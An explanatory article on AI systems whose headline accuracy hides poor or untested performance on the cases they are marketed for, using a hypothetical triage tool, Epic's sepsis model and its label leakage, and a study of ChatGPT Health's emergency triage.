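# AI systems promoted for the cases they handle worst: evidence, testing and disclosure

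## What does it mean for a system to be promoted for the cases it handles worst?

Companies often promote an AI system for one kind of case. The maker of a symptom checker may advertise it for medical emergencies, and the maker of a flood model may advertise it for record floods. These are the system's target cases. A system can do worse on its target cases than on any others and still earn an excellent test score if the test consists mostly of other cases. An invented example can show how averaging produces this result without any cheating.

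Suppose a developer builds a triage tool, software that reads a caller's symptoms and decides whether the call is an emergency or can wait. The developer tests it on 1,000 past cases, which a panel of doctors has already sorted into 40 emergencies and 960 ordinary cases. The panel's verdicts serve as the ground truth, the answers that count as correct. The tool gets 940 of the ordinary cases and 20 of the emergencies right, so the developer can truthfully advertise it as "96% accurate" even though it tells half of the people with emergencies to wait. Doctors call this under-triage, which means advising less urgent care than the case needs. Researchers have tested a real product, OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, for the same problem.

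The 96% is even less impressive than it looks, because a program that labelled every caller "ordinary" would also get 960 right. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) states the general rule that the more uneven the mix of cases, the easier it is to reach a high accuracy by giving everyone the more common label.

### How the mix of cases moves the score

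Now a health service installs the tool on a night line, where 40% of callers have emergencies. Its accuracy there is about 79%. The software is the same, and so is its skill with each kind of caller. Only the mix has changed. The formula behind this is short:

overall error = the sum, over all groups, of (the group's share of cases × the error rate in that group)

On the developer's test, ordinary cases made up 96% of the total and had an error rate of 20 in 960, or about 2.1%. Emergencies made up 4% and had an error rate of 50%. Multiplying each group's share by its error rate gives 2% for both, so the total error rate is 4%. On the night line, where emergencies make up 40% of cases, the total is 0.60 × 0.021 + 0.40 × 0.5, or a little over 21%, and nearly all of it comes from emergencies.

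The 1,000 test cases are the benchmark population, or the cases the developer tested on. The night line's callers, in their real proportions, are the target population, or everyone the product will serve in the use its seller promotes. An overall score measures performance on the benchmark population, but buyers tend to read it as performance on the target population.

The 79% assumes that the error rate within each group stays the same when the tool is moved, but it may not. Night callers might be older, or drunk, or describe their symptoms in fewer words. Such a difference between the data used to develop a system and the data it processes in use is called a distribution shift. When one occurs, the error rates change along with the shares, by an amount that cannot be calculated from the formula.

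### Sensitivity, precision and the other measures

Accuracy combines two kinds of success that several other measures separate. Sensitivity is the share of target cases that the system flags. Specificity is the share of other cases that it correctly does not flag. Precision is the share of the system's flags that are correct. Prevalence is the share of all the cases the system receives that are target cases. The values for the triage tool are as follows.

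| | Developer's test | Night line |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of emergencies | 4% | 40% |
| Accuracy | 96% | 79% |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 50% |
| Specificity | 98% | 98% |
| Precision | 50% | 94% |

Precision is higher on the night line, but accuracy is lower. An alarm there is very likely to be right because emergencies are so common, yet the tool still misses half of them. A seller could find a flattering number in either column.

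Rarity has the opposite effect on precision, lowering it. On a balanced test with 1,000 target cases and 1,000 others, a better detector, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, raises 900 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so its precision is about 95%. If only 1 case in 100 is a target, 10,000 cases include 100 targets, and the detector catches 90 of them. It also raises a false alarm on 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495. Only 90 of its 585 alarms are correct, or about 15%.

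Precision falls in the same way in real systems. Erdoğdu, Gül and colleagues (2026), in *Routine Laboratory-Based Machine Learning for Discriminating Multiple Myeloma from Clinical Mimickers*, built models to detect multiple myeloma, a bone marrow cancer, from routine blood results. Other doctors had already referred the patients on suspicion of the disease, and 48.1% of them had it. One model reached 88.5% sensitivity and 93.9% specificity, with a precision of 93.1%. Its projected precision falls to 43.4% in a general haematology clinic, where the study puts prevalence at 5%, and to 12.7% in the general population, at 1%. Precision is even lower for a weak detector. *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers* tested three commercial tools for spotting AI-generated images on pictures of western blots, a common laboratory test for proteins. If 1 image in 200 were fake, only about 1% of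 the images flagged by the best tool would be fake, compared with 0.5% of all images, so a flag would hardly be worth an editor's time to check.

Another measure common in the literature is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a system scores a random target case above a random other case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Making the target case rarer does not in itself change the AUC, so some researchers call it misleading for rare events. Van Calster and colleagues disagree, arguing that it measures ranking properly, but they concede that it is not a complete measure of performance. If a developer divided every risk estimate in a cancer model by 100, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but the model would no longer recommend advanced surgery for anyone.

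Something close to this happens in real test sets. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports results for subgroups that an ordinary evaluation would not have separated out. Among men with a high body mass index, the model had an accuracy of 0.89 and an AUC of 0.77, but its sensitivity was 0.10 ± 0.10. This means it ranked these patients fairly well but missed almost all of those it should have flagged.

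The AUC can also average over easy and hard target cases. The classic demonstration is *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019), a study of chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a model that detects collapsed lungs, among other conditions, and found that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The radiologist then sorted the test cases by whether a drain was visible. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without one. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had drains, so the overall figure mostly described patients who had already been treated. The model did worst on the untreated minority, whose lives were in danger. Nobody was advertising this research model for untreated patients, so the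 study is evidence of the averaging but not of misleading promotion. *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (2022) recommends evaluating each relevant subset separately to avoid this averaging.

### Poor performance and unmeasured performance

In all these examples, somebody had scored the system on the hard cases. Often nobody has, so a product's performance on its target cases is unknown. That is a different fault from a known weakness, where a test has shown that the system does badly on those cases.

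Without the 40 emergencies, the tool scores 940 out of 960, or 98%, on the developer's test, and the figure in the brochure rises. But the night line can then conclude nothing about emergencies from the test. Sensitivity could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, and by the group-share formula, the tool's accuracy on the night line could be anywhere from 59% to 99%.

Rare and serious cases are often hard, but not always, so a missing test doesn't show that a system handles them badly. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also looked at X-rays of bones and joints, where images showing metal hardware made up only 11% of the abnormal cases, yet the model's AUC was 0.98 on them and 0.91 overall. In a third set of images, a model for hip fractures caught 98.1% of all fractures and 90.0% of the subtle ones, a real drop but still a fairly good result. A caller with crushing chest pain may well be easier to sort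 than one who has felt tired for a month. It would be evidence of a weakness if the developer had run the test and withheld the result, but a buyer can seldom tell whether that happened.

In medical statistics, validation means testing a finished system on cases that were not used to build it, and external validation takes those cases from another place or time. Neither guarantees that the cases resemble those the system is meant for. *Targeted validation* (Sperrin, Riley and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of T-MACS, a model that estimates whether emergency patients with chest pain are having a heart attack. Researchers developed it in Manchester and later validated it in Australia and New Zealand. Sperrin and colleagues argue that the later validation offers little evidence for a hospital in London. They would stop calling models "validated" and say only that a model is "valid for"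 a particular population and setting. They call a difference between the tested population and the intended one a "validation gap". They recommend caution when there is a gap, and reweighting the results where the data allow, but they do not treat the gap as proof of failure.

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* goes further, arguing that no validation is ever final because patients and the ways of measuring them differ between places and change over time. If this is right, as seems very likely, every product has some unmeasured performance, and it matters how much of that is on the target cases. Testing a triage system without any emergencies leaves a far larger gap than not testing it at a hospital in the next city.

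The same system can do poorly on some cases and be untested on others. In the myeloma study, the model missed 4 of the 20 cancers in patients whose blood proteins looked nearly normal, a small sample, and none of the 28 in patients with the most abnormal proteins. There are no results for family doctors or emergency departments, and Erdoğdu and colleagues say the model would need recalibration and a dedicated validation before use in such settings. The projected precision of 12.7% is not evidence of how the model would perform there, because it assumes the sensitivity and specificity found in the referred patients.

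Whether a system's performance is "poor" also depends on what people would use if the system were not there. A tool that catches half of all emergencies is very poor compared with an experienced nurse, but it might be an improvement if the alternative is a phone line that nobody answers.

### What a product is promoted for

The first step is to establish what the target cases are, and a seller's own materials may conflict on this. Imagine an app called Emergency Companion. The maker advertises it by showing a man clutching his chest and promising an answer in ten seconds. Its formal intended use, the maker's official statement of what the product is for, is "general information for adults with minor complaints". The terms of service tell users to phone for an ambulance in an emergency, but anyone can foresee that a frightened user will open the app anyway. If the maker tests it on 5,000 minor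 complaints, the test matches the formal intended use but includes none of the emergencies shown in the advertising.

In the EU's AI Act, a system's "intended purpose" covers what the provider specifies in promotional and sales materials, as well as in the instructions and technical documentation (European Commission, *Article 3*). The same article defines performance as the system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. Together, these definitions suggest that a score on minor complaints would not fully describe the performance of Emergency Companion. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a sentence in the terms of service that excludes high-risk uses is not enough if the product's examples and positioning promote those uses.

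American regulators of medical devices also look beyond the official statement. Under the eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), they look for a firm's "objective intent", which they may find in labels, advertising, spoken statements, the design of the product or the circumstances of its distribution. But a firm's knowledge that doctors use its authorised device for another purpose does not by itself make that purpose an intended one. This limit seems sensible outside medicine too. People will put emergencies to any chatbot that answers health questions, but emergencies become its target cases only when the seller invites them.

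A product's marketing can conflict with its disclaimers, as a dispute over a feature from Whoop, a maker of fitness bands, shows. The feature estimated the wearer's blood pressure each day, and Whoop described it as a wellness tool, not a medical device. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Warning Letter* (2025) cited a website that spoke of "medical-grade" insights and a colour-coded gauge with a target range. The agency concluded that the feature was designed for a medical purpose despite the disclaimers, and noted that some people were using it to monitor their hypertension. According to SGB Online's *Whoop gets a win for BPI feature*, the agency closed the case in 2026, after Whoop had changed the product and its labelling and the agency had revised its guidance on wellness products. The dispute was about the feature's purpose and did not establish how well it worked.

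### Unfairness, overclaiming and misuse

Of three more familiar complaints about AI that resemble this one, subgroup unfairness is the closest. Evaluators usually look for it by splitting the results by recorded attributes such as age and sex, which *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) describes as current standard practice. But the triage tool could miss half of all emergencies among both men and women, and an audit by sex would find no difference. Conversely, a gap between groups can be unjust however a system is advertised. The model that overlooked heavy men had a serious defect, but it would fit the pattern discussed here only if someone had promoted it for heavy men.

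Plain overclaiming is simpler because the number itself is false. If a company says its detector is 99% accurate when it is 70% accurate on every kind of case, any decent test will show that the number is wrong. The triage tool's 96% was true, and repeating the developer's test would only confirm it. The advertisement was misleading because it used that number to promote the tool for different cases.

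Finally, whether a use counts as misuse depends on who chose it. The AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from the intended purpose but may well result from ordinary human behaviour. If a clinic offers a chatbot for booking appointments, and says so everywhere, a patient who types in the symptoms of a stroke is using it outside its intended purpose, though the clinic may still have a duty to plan for that patient. An owner of Emergency Companion who types in the same symptoms is using the app as advertised.

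## Why are the advertised cases so often the least tested?

Emergencies are hard to train and test a triage tool on, even for a company that advertises the tool for emergencies and so has good reason to want it to handle them well. Most of the causes of this lack of testing would affect even an entirely honest company.

### Rarity in training and in testing

A machine-learning system usually learns by reducing its training loss, which is its average error over all its training cases. Suppose that 100 callers describe the same vague stomach pain and that 20 of them have an emergency. A program that labels all 100 "ordinary" makes 20 errors, while one that labels them all "emergency" makes 80. If every error counts the same, training favours the first program, which misses every emergency in the group. The developer can reverse this by counting each missed emergency as ten errors, which changes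 the totals to 200 and 80. But the developer has to think of doing this, and it lowers accuracy in the group from 80% to 20%, which looks bad in marketing material.

Weighting can't supply missing examples, though. If 1 caller in 1,000 has a heart attack without chest pain, a training set of 20,000 calls contains about 20 such cases, and the test set is likely to contain even fewer. In the hypothetical test where the tool caught 20 of 40 emergencies, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 35% to 65%, so a developer who improved the tool might not be able to tell from a test that small.

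### Correct answers that arrive late or never

Sepsis, the body's extreme and often fatal reaction to an infection, shows how hard it can be to establish the ground truth. Doctors can often identify it afterwards but are frequently unsure while it is developing. The best available check is for a doctor to read the whole record, which is too slow for a large study. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 hospital visits and used an automated rule instead. The rule, Sepsis-3, looks for failing organs in patients for whom doctors have ordered both a culture and antibiotics. Patients whose sepsis doctors never noticed or treated are therefore counted as not having it, and a correct alarm for one of them is counted as false.

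The rule can also date the onset of sepsis later than clinicians would start treatment. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the onset time under Sepsis-3. A model could therefore predict that onset several hours ahead and still give its warning after a good doctor would have acted.

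Hospitals cannot ethically withhold antibiotics from patients who seem to need them, so they cannot run the cleanest experiment for learning which patients would have become septic without the drugs.

A shortage of experts often creates the demand for a product and also makes it harder to test. For example, a health service may buy a triage tool because it has too few experienced triage nurses, but those same nurses would have to take time away from patients to label the test calls.

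### New events, deceivers and sellers

Test sets consist of past cases, but some products are sold for cases with no close precedent, such as record-breaking weather. A pandemic can likewise bring a hospital patients who differ from those in the test set. *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (Mayo Clinic Platform, 2022) cites an analysis by the news outlet STAT, which found that a widely used sepsis model from Epic, an American supplier of hospital record software, had lost much of its predictive value over time. Mayo Clinic Platform attributes the drop to changes in the patients during COVID-19. However, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which the model ranked patients by risk about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19, although the number of alerts differed greatly.

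People trying to fool a detector deliberately change the cases it sees. Someone forging a war photograph can run several drafts through a public detector and post only the one that passes. A test set of fakes made before the detector existed contains no images selected this way.

Sellers gain from a high overall figure. A company that includes emergencies in its test looks worse than a rival that leaves them out. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that many organisations can't rely on vendors' figures because developers usually build their models for a different population, task or setting.

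### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic's sepsis model is a well-documented case that involved several of these causes. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model uses logistic regression, a weighted formula, to turn facts from a patient's record into a risk score from 0 to 100. It updates the score every 15 to 20 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chose. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8.

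Epic (2019) promoted its sepsis model for early warning. It described how the model had helped a Florida health system find patients in the early stages of sepsis, and pointed out that the risk of dying rises by 4% with each hour without treatment. Two years later, in a statement quoted in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich), the company said the model's purpose was to identify harder-to-recognise patients who might otherwise have been missed. The target cases, then, are patients with sepsis whose doctors have not yet noticed it.

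In 2021, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of Epic's sepsis model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They used the scores the model had already produced for nearly 28,000 patients, over more than 38,000 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. The AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. At a threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (a sensitivity of 33%) and raised alerts on 18% of all hospital stays.

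Further counts in Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* allow a rough estimate of the model's sensitivity in the target cases, where doctors overlook the sepsis. Of the patients the model missed, 60% received antibiotics in time and about 680 did not. The model caught another 183 patients who had not received timely antibiotics. Its sensitivity was therefore about 21% among patients treated late or not at all, compared with about 39% among those treated in time. The model did worse on the group that needed it more, although late treatment is an imperfect sign that doctors had overlooked the sepsis.

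Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team, and had skipped the tuning that a hospital would do before using the model. It added that the model would probably have found the 183 patients. The threshold objection is fair regarding the number of alerts, but the AUC does not depend on the threshold, and with a higher one the model would have missed even more patients. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over what counts as sepsis and when it begins.

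### How a model can learn from doctors' suspicions

That disagreement over timing matters a great deal. A model can end up detecting the doctor's suspicion instead of the disease, in four steps:

1. The developer marks which past patients had sepsis and when it began. For the first version, Epic identified the patients from billing codes and set the onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics.
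2. The developer gives the model the patients' records, which include the doctors' own actions. Epic's director of nursing informatics, interviewed in Siwicki, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, said that the model's 50 variables included medication orders.
3. Doctors who suspect sepsis order blood cultures and antibiotics. Patients with such orders have sepsis much more often than other patients, so the training process gives the orders a large weight.
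4. In use, the score rises once the doctor has acted. Before that, a patient with unnoticed sepsis has no such orders, and the record resembles that of a patient without sepsis.

Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer leaks into the data used to predict it. Leakage raises the model's score on any test that includes the hours after a doctor has acted, but it doesn't help the model make predictions before then, which is what the hospital bought it to do.

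Kamran and colleagues tested for leakage by changing which predictions they counted. They used 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. For each stay, they took the highest score up to a cut-off, then repeated this with earlier and earlier cut-offs. The earliest cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors often use when they suspect sepsis), if that came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

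| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any of these orders as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, which covers the target cases, the model ranked patients no better than chance. Its precision of 5% was about the same as the share of all stays that involved sepsis, so doctors would have learned nothing from an alert. These hours were not unusual, since in 84.8% of the stays with sepsis, doctors had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria.

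Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, said in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that the team suspected the records reflected doctors' own suspicions of sepsis, perhaps unintentionally. The timing supports this. The AUC fell furthest, to 0.53, when the researchers counted only predictions made before a blood culture, which doctors tend to order when they strongly suspect sepsis. It hardly fell, to 0.61, when they counted only predictions made before an order for fluids.

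Leakage may not account for the whole drop, because models also have less data early in a stay. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 orders on record at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored doctors' orders and used data such as vital signs and age. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. On that comparison, more than half of the drop might come from the difficulty of predicting early in a stay, so even a model free of leakage could do worst on the cases it was sold for.

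The study covered one hospital, but results elsewhere were also poor. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Texas. The first version of the model had a sensitivity of 14.7% for sepsis within six hours of an alert and a median warning time of zero minutes.

Some studies of patient outcomes are more favourable. At MetroHealth, a health system in Ohio, researchers randomly assigned emergency patients to usual care or to care with the alert. Patients in the alert group received antibiotics almost an hour sooner, according to Epic's director of nursing informatics, and spent more days alive and out of hospital, according to MetroHealth. Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* that Epic, responding to Kamran and colleagues, also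 cited a 44% reduction in the odds of dying from sepsis. That figure is weaker evidence because it comes from comparing patients before and after the alert was introduced. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, warn that hospitals may just have been detecting milder cases by then.

The randomised result is harder to dismiss, but it does not contradict the finding on timing. An alert may speed up treatment for patients staff already suspect of having sepsis. That would be a real benefit, but a different one from finding patients nobody has noticed.

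### The second version

All the accuracy results so far are for the first version of the model. In 2022, Epic released a second version, which combines many small decision trees. Hospitals can adjust it using their own records. Epic also replaced its definition of sepsis with Sepsis-3, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*.

The second version is clearly better. Wong and colleagues compared both versions on the same patients in four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 for the second and 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. They also repeated the test that the first version had failed, counting only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. The second version's AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. When it caught a case, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors acted, depending on the health system.

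Dutta and colleagues ran the second version silently on 198,494 visits in Massachusetts, so its scores could not affect care. Using the Sepsis-3 definition, they found an AUC of 0.89, which did not drop when they counted only predictions made before orders for blood cultures or antibiotics. The AUC fell to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate order. A combined measure of precision and sensitivity rose with this cut-off, which suggests that the cut-off also changed the mix of patients, so the lower AUC is hard to interpret.

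The AUC of 0.47 is therefore a historical result only for hospitals that have switched to the second version. Wong and colleagues report that in August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations used that version and more than 100 still used the original.

The improvement also depends on how performance is measured. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied 31,951 stays in Massachusetts, using the second version without local adjustment. When they took the highest relevant score for each patient, as most studies do, the AUC was 0.86, with about 6 false alerts for every true one. When they checked hour by hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. The second method is closer to doctors' experience, because they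 receive alerts during the stay, without knowing which score will be the highest. Hour-by-hour performance was considerably better in the other two studies, where hospitals had adjusted the model to their own patients.

Some of the target cases are still unmeasured. The tests of the second version can't include patients whose sepsis nobody treated. Wong and colleagues also followed Epic's advice to discard scores from the first hour of a visit when no blood count was available, which excluded 9.8% to 30.1% of the sepsis cases, depending on the health system. The model's performance on those patients is unknown.

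### Clear-cut patients and hidden subtypes

The later studies also show an older problem in medical testing, the spectrum effect. In 1978, David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein described how a diagnostic test can look better than it is when researchers try it on people who are obviously ill and people who are obviously well, because doctors order the test for patients in between. Advanced disease is easier to detect, which raises sensitivity, and healthy volunteers rarely have anything that resembles the disease, which raises specificity.

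Dutta and colleagues found a similar pattern in the emergency department. Among patients whom triage nurses had classed as "less urgent", the AUC was 0.95, though only 30 of them had sepsis. Among those needing immediate attention, it was 0.74. Most people in the first group are not very ill, so a patient with sepsis stands out. In the second group, nearly everyone has alarming vital signs, whether or not they have sepsis. This is another reason the invented triage tool's error rates might change on the night line.

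A related problem, hidden stratification, occurs when a broad label such as "sepsis" or "collapsed lung" covers several subtypes and the system handles one of them badly. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, who studied the chest drains, found it where a subtype was rare, had unreliable labels or looked only subtly different from normal, and where the system relied on a misleading clue. Chest drains and antibiotic orders are both clues of this kind, because each is a sign that a doctor has already found the problem.

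Some patients arrive at the hospital with sepsis, and others develop it during their stay, when they are often already ill with something else. Wong and colleagues think the second version is probably better at detecting sepsis that is present on arrival, because it did best in the health systems where more of the cases began in the emergency department. They inferred this from differences between health systems and did not score the two kinds separately.

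An overall AUC can hide weaker performance in a group, even a large one. In the study by Tuttle and colleagues, patients over 69 accounted for 550 of the 1,049 sepsis cases, but the AUC for that age group was only 0.75, compared with 0.86 overall. The overall figure is higher partly because it rises when the system ranks a sick 80-year-old above a healthy 25-year-old, which is not much help on a ward of elderly patients.

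### When the target cases are easy

A system may still perform well on its target cases. A textbook stroke, for example, suddenly causes a drooping face, a weak arm and slurred speech, and few harmless conditions look like that. A triage tool might catch nearly every caller with these symptoms but miss a stroke that causes only dizziness, so a test made up of textbook strokes would overstate how well the tool detects strokes.

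Rarity is also a poor guide to difficulty. Among the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, MetroHealth had the lowest rate of sepsis, at 2.2% of visits, and the highest AUC, at 0.92. The two systems where sepsis was most common, at 5.9% and 7.1%, had the lowest AUCs, at 0.82 and 0.85. Dutta and colleagues scored the second version against three definitions of sepsis. It ranked patients best under the narrowest definition, which only 1.2% of visits met, although it had been trained on a different one.

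## Do AI triage tools recognise emergencies?

ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's chatbot for health questions, recognises a textbook stroke. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) described a stroke to it 32 times, and each time it told the patient to go to the emergency department. When they described an asthma attack that had continued after four uses of an inhaler, it gave that advice only 4 times out of 32. News reports said that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, which was an average over two conditions, one of them asthma.

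### What OpenAI said about urgency

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. Its announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), says the product can help with test results, doctors' appointments, diet, exercise and insurance, but is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". It says more than 260 physicians shaped the product's answers over two years, including "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician". OpenAI evaluates the underlying model on HealthBench, its own set of health conversations with physician-written marking criteria, which it says reward "appropriate escalation of care" among other qualities. The announcement gives no results for emergencies.

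Emergencies are therefore less clearly a target case for OpenAI's product than for the invented Emergency Companion, whose advertising showed a man clutching his chest. But OpenAI promoted advice about urgency, and a product can't give good advice about urgency if it fails to recognise the most urgent patients. Ramaswamy and colleagues made the link between OpenAI's promotion and emergencies look a little stronger than it was by quoting OpenAI as having designed the product to "recommend" how urgently to seek follow-up. OpenAI's sentence does not contain that word.

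### The test and its results

The researchers, most of them at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York, ran the main test from 9 to 11 January through the ordinary web interface. They wrote 30 clinical scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and medical history and one that added findings such as blood results and vital signs. Each of the 60 resulting cases had 16 variants, which differed in the patient's race and sex and in whether they included a remark, such as a friend's opinion that it was nothing serious, or an obstacle, such as a lack of insurance. This produced 960 responses.

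Three physicians on the team used clinical guidelines to decide the correct advice on a four-level scale. They chose a single correct level for half of the vignettes and accepted either of two neighbouring levels for the rest. The results below are for the vignettes with a single correct level.

| Correct advice | Vignettes | Responses | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35% |
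| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 77% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48% |

Accuracy was lowest for the least and most urgent cases. ChatGPT Health gave overly urgent advice in 65% of the responses to patients who could have stayed at home, though it sent none of them to the emergency department. In 33 of the 64 responses to emergencies, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the training data may contain too few very mild and very serious cases. This is plausible, but they could not check it with their test.

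Missing information explains much of the error in mild cases. ChatGPT Health over-triaged 95% of the home-care cases when the message contained only symptoms and history, compared with 34% when it also included findings. For one patient with a sore throat, it always recommended home care when a strep test was negative. Without a test result, it usually advised seeing a doctor within two days, as a cautious doctor might well do.

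### The two patients behind the 52%

The four emergency vignettes described only two patients, one with the asthma attack and the other with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The asthma patient accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. After a peer reviewer questioned the sample size, the researchers added four textbook emergencies on 27 January. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* gives the number of under-triaged responses for each condition.

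| Condition | With findings | Symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Anaphylaxis (severe allergic reaction) | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Bacterial meningitis | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Aortic dissection (tear in the main artery) | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

The 52% under-triage rate combines very different results for the two original patients. The rate was 88% for the asthma patient, whom the researchers judged to be heading for respiratory failure, and 16% for the patient with ketoacidosis. In Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026), Alex Ruani, a health misinformation researcher at University College London, puts the chance of false reassurance for someone with either condition at "50/50", which matches neither result. The 64 responses also concern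 only two patients, which makes them much weaker evidence than responses about 64 patients, so a margin of error that treats them as independent is too narrow.

With the textbook emergencies included, the under-triage rate falls to 33 of 192, or 17%. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, an anonymous reviewer similarly noted that ChatGPT Health seemed to handle emergencies better than the paper had first suggested. The reviewer also objected that the figure of 960 responses overstated the amount of testing, because the variants hardly affected the answers. Both criticisms are fair. But 17% isn't the product's true rate, since nobody chose these six conditions to match the emergencies that users bring to it. The results are compatible with any rate from 0 to 88%, depending on how common each condition is among those users.

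The figure also depends on which patients the physicians counted as clear emergencies. In 12 other scenarios, including a suspected blood clot in the leg and bleeding in the gut, they accepted either the emergency department or a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. ChatGPT Health recommended the slower option in 73% of its responses to these scenarios, and almost none counted as errors. The measured under-triage would have been far higher if the physicians had required the emergency department for all 12. If they had accepted the slower option for the asthma patient, the only remaining errors would have been the 5 in 32 for ketoacidosis.

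ChatGPT Health's errors are harder to excuse because its explanations sometimes identified the problem but underestimated its urgency. In one response it described the asthma patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor ventilation, then discounted it because nothing proved "immediate respiratory failure". Some responses correctly named early or mild ketoacidosis but said it could wait a day, although even mild ketoacidosis is an emergency. Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, says in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that the tool struggled with complicated scenarios that had an "element of time". A stroke is clearly dangerous from its description, but the danger in the asthma case was how the attack was likely to progress. The comparison is slightly uncertain because OpenAI may have changed the model in the two weeks between the main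 test and the test on textbook cases.

Advisory Board overstated another result when it reported that ChatGPT Health was almost 12 times more likely to downplay symptoms if a friend had called them nothing serious. The figure, 11.7, is an odds ratio for any change in the advice, whether more or less urgent, and it applies only to vignettes with two acceptable answers. In those vignettes, such remarks raised the share of changed answers from 3% to 13%, and nearly all the changed answers were still acceptable. The remarks had no significant effect on under-triage in vignettes with one correct answer.

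### Suicide warnings

The researchers also recorded when ChatGPT Health displayed its banner for the American 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. The main test included two patients with suicidal thoughts, one of whom had thought about an overdose. For that patient, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory results. The researchers then added five more such patients, and the banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses across all seven.

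Ramaswamy and colleagues describe the pattern as "paradoxically inverted relative to clinical severity", but their counts support a weaker claim. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses to patients who had thought of a method, and in 23 of 96 responses to patients who had active suicidal thoughts but no method. All 23 were responses to one patient. In their reply to the reviewers, they wrote that they had found no systematic relationship between the banner and severity.

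The banner appeared inconsistently, which is a serious fault in a safeguard because users can't tell when it will fail. This result is also easier to interpret than the triage scores, since the researchers only had to check whether the banner appeared.

### The dispute over normal use

One reviewer objected that emergencies were unlikely to be the main use of ChatGPT Health, because most questions are less urgent and people in emergencies tend to call an ambulance. The researchers replied that HealthBench includes emergency referrals, that the product is available at all hours and does not exclude emergencies, and that even rare failures can cause serious harm when many people use it.

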